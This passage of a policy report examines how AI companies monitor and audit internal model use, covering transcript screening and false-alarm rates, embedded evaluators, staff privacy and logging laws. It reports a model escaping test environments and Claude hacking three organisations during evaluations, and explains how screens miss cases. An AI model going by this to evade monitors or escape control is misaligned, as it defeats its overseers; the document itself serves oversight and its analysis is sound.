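Who receives an alert also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for days. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This makes sense when the model misbehaves without the user's knowledge, but if the user is misusing the model, the alert goes to the person responsible, who can let the session continue.

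An auditor would find answers to only some basic questions in the July and August posts:

| Question | Answer in the two posts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What does the monitor examine? | Internal activity, tool actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events | Stated |
| What does OpenAI store? | No list, though staff could replay some past situations | Partly stated |
| How much internal use does it monitor? | Categories of work and model, but no overall percentage | Partly stated |
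| Who reviews alerts? | Three teams for the most serious; the user for long-running sessions | Partly stated |
| Who can read the records? | Users can inspect their own long-running sessions | Partly stated |
| How long does OpenAI keep them? | None | Not disclosed |
| Who can change or delete them? | None | Not disclosed |

"Not disclosed" means only that neither post answers the question. OpenAI may answer it elsewhere.

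OpenAI still had transcripts from early July when outside researchers arrived on 29 July, so it keeps some for at least three weeks. Three weeks would be long enough to investigate a break-in but far too short to investigate a secret loyalty, which might not come to light for years.

OpenAI also says it is getting better at collecting and monitoring security logs. This doesn't imply that the logs are tamper-evident.

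### What Anthropic monitors

Anthropic described its own changes on 31 August. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, they include a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or gets internet access, blocks it, and alerts the people overseeing the task. Anthropic had added similar protections to its reinforcement learning and planned to extend monitoring to most other internal use of advanced agents. The reported plan gives no date for this extension and does not specify which uses are excluded.

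Two of the changes would make any log more useful. Anthropic is strengthening identity checks on internal services, which makes it harder to send a request under a colleague's name. It is also reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach model weights or customer data, so an auditor has fewer accounts to examine.

Anthropic's main safety policy calls for protection against insiders and recommends that the industry extend this protection "up to and including the CEO", according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The recommendation to the industry doesn't bind Anthropic. The policy also promises a report on overall risk every three to six months, but Anthropic says only that it will work towards having outsiders review the reports. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its separate compliance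 framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally deployed models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise from getting around oversight.

### How an audit of stored transcripts works

An audit of stored transcripts needs a narrow question. "Did anything bad happen?" gives a reviewer nothing to look for, whereas "Did anyone use a helpful-only model last quarter for work outside an approved project?" has an answer. The auditors could then proceed as follows:

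1. They write down what would count as a violation, with a few examples of things that wouldn't.
2. They select every helpful-only session from the quarter, and check the list against separate records of when machines loaded those models.
3. An AI model screens the sessions and marks the messages that look like violations.
4. People read the marked sessions, with the requester's role and project file beside them.
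5. For anything still unexplained, they trace related activity, such as the account's other sessions, the agents it started, and any new model that came out of the work.
6. They record the finding and their reasons, including the reasons for clearing a session. If they record this in the tamper-evident log, nobody can quietly drop an awkward result later.

Anthropic found its own July incidents by reviewing stored records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff went through 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Insider misuse would probably be harder to find, because an attack on an outside company involves connections that should not occur in a sealed test, whereas a request to fine-tune a model is ordinary work.

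The most detailed advice on the third step comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used AI to search its own test transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search, then having people read the flagged cases and tighten the criteria. Starting broadly makes sense because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases the reviewers missed.

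CAISI also ran several reviewer models on the same transcripts. When the models disagreed, the rules were often unclear, so staff rewrote the rules. Combining the models' scores reduced the effect of any single model's mistakes. Staff asked the models to give message numbers, which saved people from searching long transcripts. They also stored each human verdict, which let them test later versions of the screen against it.

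The reviewer models often couldn't determine from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded at its task, and they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the result and the intended solution.

CAISI gives no error rates, so it's hard to know how well the finished system works. Its task was also easier than reviewing internal use in one respect, because many tests come with a correct solution and an engineer's everyday work doesn't. The nearest equivalent is the approved project plan, which is another reason for companies to keep one.

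The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack were less happy with their AI readers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). AI screening is good enough to choose what people read first, but a person should reach the conclusion.

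### Nine real cases among a thousand flags

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company screens a million sessions, of which 10 are abusive. The screen catches 90% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 abusive sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is abusive. If a person needs 15 minutes to read each flagged session, reading them all takes about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

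Catching more of the abuse barely helps with this. A screen that never missed an abusive session would still bury 10 real cases among 1,000 false ones. Reducing the false alarms helps much more, and the company can do that by adding further checks. In this invented example, the company first compares each flagged session with the requester's role and approved projects, which clears 90% of the harmless sessions but also one abusive one. A second screen, using a different model, clears 95% of the remaining harmless sessions and one more abusive one:

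| After this step | Abusive sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Share that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| First screen | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Role and project check | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Second screen | 7 | 5 | 58% |

People now have 12 sessions to read, which takes three hours.

The second screen helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two copies of the same model, given the same text, would probably raise many of the same false alarms. A different model is better, and different information, such as the compute record, may be better still.

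But this process misses three of the ten abusive sessions. The one that the role check cleared probably belongs to somebody senior, whose duties can justify almost any request. A company could reduce this risk by not letting the role check clear any session that used a helpful-only model or a lot of compute.

Screening a smaller set of sessions can help more than improving the screen. If half of the abuse happens in the 1,000 sessions that used helpful-only models, one in 200 of those sessions is abusive, compared with one in 100,000 across all sessions. Applied to those 1,000 sessions, the original screen would flag four or five real cases and about one false one, with no extra checks.

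Grouping flags by account also helps. If a company has 5,000 accounts and false alarms fall evenly, every million sessions across the company will produce an average of 0.2 false alarms per account, so nine flags on one account would stand out. In practice, false alarms will cluster on safety researchers and security engineers, because their normal work looks suspicious. Reviewers should compare them with colleagues who do the same job.

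The Anthropic figures from Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. If people read 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, they read one in 2,000. If ten of the flagged transcripts were serious cases and people picked their 50 at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of reading at least one of the ten. Anthropic presumably ranks the transcripts first, so the real chance should be much higher, but it depends almost entirely on the ranking.

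### Internal auditors and the board

Even a perfect screen of internal use achieves little if the person it flags can tell the reviewers to stop. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for dangerous models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject those recommendations, although a board committee oversees the decisions. This arrangement gives the leadership expert advice, but it wasn't designed to investigate them.

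Banks and listed companies normally have an internal audit function, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Logging and access controls fall under systems, while the power to override a control falls under governance. An audit aimed at insiders would need to cover both, because an executive could exempt a project from logging even if the logger works.

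Gomez and colleagues expect audits of systems to be easier than audits of models. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed, and the results stay valid for longer because logging software changes more slowly than models. An AI company could therefore start auditing its logs without first hiring scarce AI safety specialists.

The company also has to decide who does the audits. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm looks more independent but has to see sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists and gives them only the access they need.

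How often audits happen matters more for logs than for most things auditors examine, because logs expire. If a company keeps records for 90 days and its auditors come once a year, about three-quarters of the year's records will be gone before the auditors arrive. The company should either keep records longer or have its auditors check them continuously.

Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to act against the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett, who doubted how independent an internal auditor could be in a fast-moving company run by its founders. A company would find it hard to solve that problem internally, which is the main argument for bringing in outsiders.

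### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify AI companies' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers internal deployment, information security and how companies make safety decisions. Gomez and colleagues found that existing outside assessments concentrated on testing particular models and on general security certificates, and largely missed the risks of using a model internally before release.

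Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels still need technical work before auditors can use them.

Published levels would be especially useful for claims about logs. "An auditor reviewed our logging" could mean that the auditor read the company's policy, or that the auditor picked a thousand model calls from network records and looked for each one in the log. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, as a review of the policy alone would be.

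### The embedded evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will watch models in training, follow decisions, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

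An evaluator like this could help expose a project that was exempted from logging. If they heard about the project in casual conversation, they could ask to see its log entries and find none.

OpenAI's first arrangements are much narrower. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI. The access can include source code, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. What each organisation will do is laid out by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

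- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Among other things, it will assess whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can sample the monitoring records for that run.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
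- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All four assignments concern how models behave or how well OpenAI tests them. None audits what staff ask models to do, so they would be unlikely to catch an executive who misuses an obedient model. Apollo's assignment comes closest to such an audit because it draws on evidence from internal use, but it looks for disloyalty only in the models. thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

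In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. This is better than no access, but it isn't the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised.

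The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters report published by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

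Apollo's terms on redactions are a reasonable compromise. OpenAI can't ask for one just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. With logs, though, the confidential part may be the evidence. If reviewers report that an executive ran an unapproved project but leave out its purpose, readers can't judge how serious it was.

Funding is a problem for almost any evaluator. Anthropic pays its first evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already do business together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that they had agreed to train 30,000 people to use Claude with Accenture's clients. A public letter signed by more than 100 researchers says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears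 not to meet the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, METR would use its own money. It takes none from AI companies or their executives. METR acknowledges that the companies give it free access to models, so it still depends on them in smaller ways. Critics have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should pay for this work in the long run. That would be a clear improvement, because a company couldn't then end an awkward investigation by declining to renew a contract.

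For now, a company can still end the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that all of this is voluntary. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that at the end of November, Amodei called for legislation that would provide for embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

### Staff privacy

Employees type private things into a work assistant, such as complaints about their manager and questions about their health. OpenAI's coding monitor limits the intrusion by showing people only the interactions that look problematic. This is a sensible default, and it weakens an audit less than one might expect. In the example with a million sessions, the first screen missed one abusive session. A person reading unflagged sessions at random would almost certainly not find it, but would read many innocent colleagues' conversations.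 Auditors could better estimate what the screen misses by adding invented abusive sessions and counting how many it flags.

Reviewers can also work without names until they decide to investigate. Before then, they need to know only the requester's role, such as engineer on the training team. A chief executive would still be identifiable, because only one person has that role, but that seems acceptable given how much harm an executive could do with the same tools.

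Gomez and colleagues list ways to limit exposure to outside auditors, such as secure rooms, different levels of access, and access that expires. Similar limits could make it easier to let evaluators read Slack. Evaluators might, for instance, see the channels for a project under audit but not private messages between colleagues.

A worse danger is that executives could use the log against their own staff. If an engineer asks a model to help draft a complaint to a regulator, the log records the request. A chief executive who can search the log freely could use it to find whistleblowers, even though it is meant to catch misuse by executives. Every search should therefore require a stated purpose and approval from someone outside the chief executive's control, and should itself be logged.

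Some rules for embedded evaluators create a similar risk. If an OpenAI employee the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Reuters also reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees observe evaluators at work. These rules protect trade secrets but make it hard for an engineer to report an executive in confidence. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi says, they could discourage others from talking.

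## What laws and standards require

None of the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York clearly requires a developer to keep a tamper-evident log of what its own staff ask its models to do. US brokers, by contrast, have had strict rules against altering their electronic records since the 1990s. A legal duty would be harder to drop than voluntary logging, which a company can stop whenever it becomes inconvenient.

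### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI built into products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help its provider and the organisation using it monitor how it works. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a wanted person's face. Those logs must show when each search began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match,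 and who checked the result. The operator doesn't have to keep inputs that matched nothing. aai-institute's *record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other high-risk systems.

Article 12 doesn't mention tampering, so a company could keep these logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the system's provider. Six months is probably too short for investigating a secret loyalty.

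The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

Most internal use at an AI company will probably never be high-risk. A coding agent that edits a training script, for example, isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A tool that checks engineers' work might be, because the employment category includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If an AI reviewer that screens staff prompts falls into this category, the company will have to log the reviewer's activity, though not necessarily the prompts it screens, and tell workers and their representatives before using it.

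### Does the EU Act reach internal use?

The EU AI Act never expressly includes or excludes internal deployment, so Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls whether it is covered an open question. The main argument for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its engineers a new coding agent seems to be doing that, at least if some of them work in the EU. If they all work in San Francisco, the company has a better case that the Act doesn't apply, though Pistillo also considers an argument based on whether people in the EU use the system's output.

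Two research exemptions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, make this harder to settle. One excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Pistillo and Kwon and Casper both read the Act's research exemptions narrowly, although an AI company could try to describe nearly everything its staff do as research. On their reading, a safety team's deliberately disloyal test model would be exempt, but a system that speeds up work on the company's next commercial model would not. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, supports this reading. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, product-oriented research is exempt only until the company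 puts the system into service or on the market.

This reading fits the text of the Act but is hard to apply, because staff may come to rely on a system gradually, with no single day on which testing ends. A usage log would help by showing when use grew from ten testers to a thousand daily users.

The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, apply when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research agents fit this exception. A regulator could reply that the agents are essential because they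 build the models that are the company's product.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers of these models can comply with the AI Act. It binds only companies that sign it, but other developers must still show that they comply with the Act.

The Code addresses insiders more directly than the high-risk rules do. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models, and tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models. A company might well meet the first requirement by logging internal use, but neither provision specifically requires a log of every request, let alone a tamper-evident one. The Code also requires companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but they can do so without keeping everyday prompts.

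The AI Office would also learn less about a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper explain that a company must submit the detailed reports when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, expressly cover internal use. Their texts are nearly identical. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send regulators confidential summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

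Neither law requires a log of requests. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators get summaries, without the underlying data or any independent way to check them. The laws also require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word.

A framework can still create a logging duty indirectly. Delaney and colleagues explain that both laws require a company to follow its own framework but set no minimum standard for it. If a company promises in its framework to log every request to a helpful-only model, it has to keep that promise. It can drop the promise whenever it wants by revising the framework and publishing the change within 30 days, though outsiders could then notice the removal.

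California's law does not clearly cover secret loyalties. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A model that secretly favours the chief executive might do none of these things for years. The company could then leave it out of every quarterly summary without obviously breaking the law.

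The two states differ in other ways that matter for catching insiders:

- New York requires large developers to register and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so its regulators have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.
- New York requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
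- California protects whistleblowers whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires an anonymous channel for their concerns. An engineer who stumbles on an executive's strange training job might not qualify. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law has no equivalent protection.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If the auditors only compare a company's conduct with its published framework, they may never examine a log that the framework doesn't mention.

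### How brokers keep their records

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is more demanding. It requires brokers to keep business messages, including internal ones, for at least three years, and records such as trade ledgers for at least six.

From 1997, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, they can instead use a system with an audit trail. This trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The system must also be able to recreate the original record.

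Suppose a trader writes "Buy before the announcement" and a manager later tries to change "before" to "after". Write-once storage preserves the original message, so the manager can only add a second version. With an audit trail, the manager can change the message, but an investigator can see the edit and restore the original. The audit trail may reveal more about the attempted cover-up because it records which account made the change.

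Write-once storage proves that a message is the one the broker stored only if nobody could have switched off the lock or replaced the whole archive. An audit trail proves what changed only if a manager who edits a record can't also edit the trail. Neither option requires the broker to give a check value to an outside witness, so both protect less against a dishonest administrator than a witnessed hash chain does.

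The SEC allowed the second option largely because brokers complained that write-once storage was outdated. Many kept a separate write-once archive just to satisfy the rule, while their staff worked in other systems. The SEC also wanted a rule that didn't tie brokers to one technology. The second option makes sense for a customer's account record, which has to change when the customer moves. It makes less sense for a log of model requests, because nobody has a good reason to edit a past request. The main exception is deleting personal data, which a company can do by destroying the encryption key.

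The amendment also lets a senior executive of the broker promise regulators access to the electronic records. Previously, an outside party had to make that promise. The same change would suit an AI company's executives, so an AI log meant to catch misconduct by executives should still require the outside party.

Even a strict storage rule preserves only the messages that reach storage. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it hadn't kept business messages that staff sent by text and WhatsApp on their personal phones. Many other firms paid penalties for the same thing. An AI company would face the same problem if staff ran models outside the logged gateway.

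### An optional item in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for companies that build or sell AI agents. Companies that want certification must meet its logging requirement, according to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*. They should log enough activity, such as inputs, processing steps and outputs, to investigate incidents, and keep the logs for an "appropriate" period.

Log integrity is only a supplemental item, and companies can be certified without it. The item suggests making logs tamper-evident and independently verifiable, so that investigators can detect gaps, omissions and reordering. This is the clearest description of a tamper-evident log in any of these AI rules.

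A screenshot showing write-once storage or hashed entries can be enough evidence for this item, but it shows only that the setting was on at the time. An auditor would learn more by asking for an old checkpoint and checking whether today's log is consistent with it.

### What researchers want companies to report

Delaney and colleagues want regulators to know whether companies log all interactions with internal models and whether anyone analyses the logs for unusual patterns. They also want companies to report how many employees can use the models, fine-tune them or access the weights, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. The last number is especially useful to an auditor, who could compare it with the number of accounts in the log.

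*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* also mentions interaction logging, but only as one example in a list of safety measures a company might report. The disclosures it proposes don't include how long the company keeps the logs or who can change them. A company could therefore report that it logs interactions even if its administrators can delete any entry and the logs expire after a month.

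Kwon and Casper discuss continuous logging of system changes, test results and incident reports as an option for regulators. They also describe a problem with quarterly summaries: a company could fine-tune a model every day and never report the changes because each one looks too small to matter. A continuous log would help by showing how much the model had changed over three months. It wouldn't necessarily show that an executive had requested any of the changes, so a rule aimed at insiders would have to cover the requests too.

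Regulators can't easily fill these gaps by demanding documents because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they must know a system exists before they can ask about it.

### Should logging be a legal duty?

The best argument for a legal duty to log is that the people with the most power to stop voluntary logging include the people it is meant to catch. A legal duty would give an administrator a reason to refuse an executive who asks for an exemption, and would make refusing less dangerous for the administrator's career. It would also keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one, since both would have to keep logs. Kwon and Casper worry about this kind of competitive pressure in security generally.

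Cost is a possible objection to requiring these logs, though storage is a small part of it. At $20 per terabyte per month, a plausible cloud price, a company that logs 400 gigabytes a day would pay about $17,500 a month to keep six years of entries. A company with a hundred times as much to store would pay less than $2 million a month. Reviewing the logs costs more, and regulators would need staff who can understand them. A law could exempt small companies by applying only above a size threshold, as California's heavier requirements do.

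Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Companies have good reason to fear that secrets given to a regulator could leak or become public through freedom-of-information requests. Delaney and colleagues add that a detailed account of a company's defences against insiders could help an insider evade those defences. They therefore want companies to submit it in a separate confidential annex. They also suggest considering whether a misbehaving AI system could read the reports.

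Keeping outsiders away also makes vulnerabilities harder to find and fix. In 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix.

A large store of prompts also attracts thieves and litigants. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Those were customers' chats, but lawyers could seek a company's internal log in the same way. Staff who know this may avoid asking a model frank questions about a product's dangers, or may ask them on an unlogged system. Companies might also examine their own conduct less closely if they expect to have to disclose what they find.

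These objections weigh heavily against sending prompts to a government database, but much less against requiring companies to store them internally. A law could require developers to log requests to their most capable and helpful-only models, keep the entries for several years, and send a regulator regular checkpoints, which contain no prompts. The regulator would ask for particular entries only during an audit or investigation. Thieves and litigants would still have a reason to try to obtain the log, so the law should also limit who can search it and for what purpose.

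Such a law should specify what the log must prove, not which technology to use, or it may become as outdated as the write-once rule. It would also need penalties for executives. Kwon and Casper suggest personal liability for those who knowingly misrepresent how their company uses its internal systems. Investigators could prove such misrepresentation much more easily with a log that the executive couldn't rewrite.

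### The rules side by side

| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | Must events be logged? | Must inputs be kept? | Must tampering be detectable? | How long are records kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably, if the internal system is high-risk | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only matched inputs in remote biometric identification | No | At least six months |
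| EU Code of Practice | Arguably | No specific duty to log requests | No specific duty | No specific duty | At least five years for incident records; no period for request logs |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | No period for request logs |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No | No period for request logs |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (brokers only) | Yes, including internal business messages | Yes, for the listed types of record | Yes, messages in full | Yes with an audit trail; write-once storage prevents changes instead | Three or six years for most records |
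| AIUC-1 (voluntary) | Only for systems that a company chooses to certify | Yes | Given as an example | Optional | An "appropriate" period |
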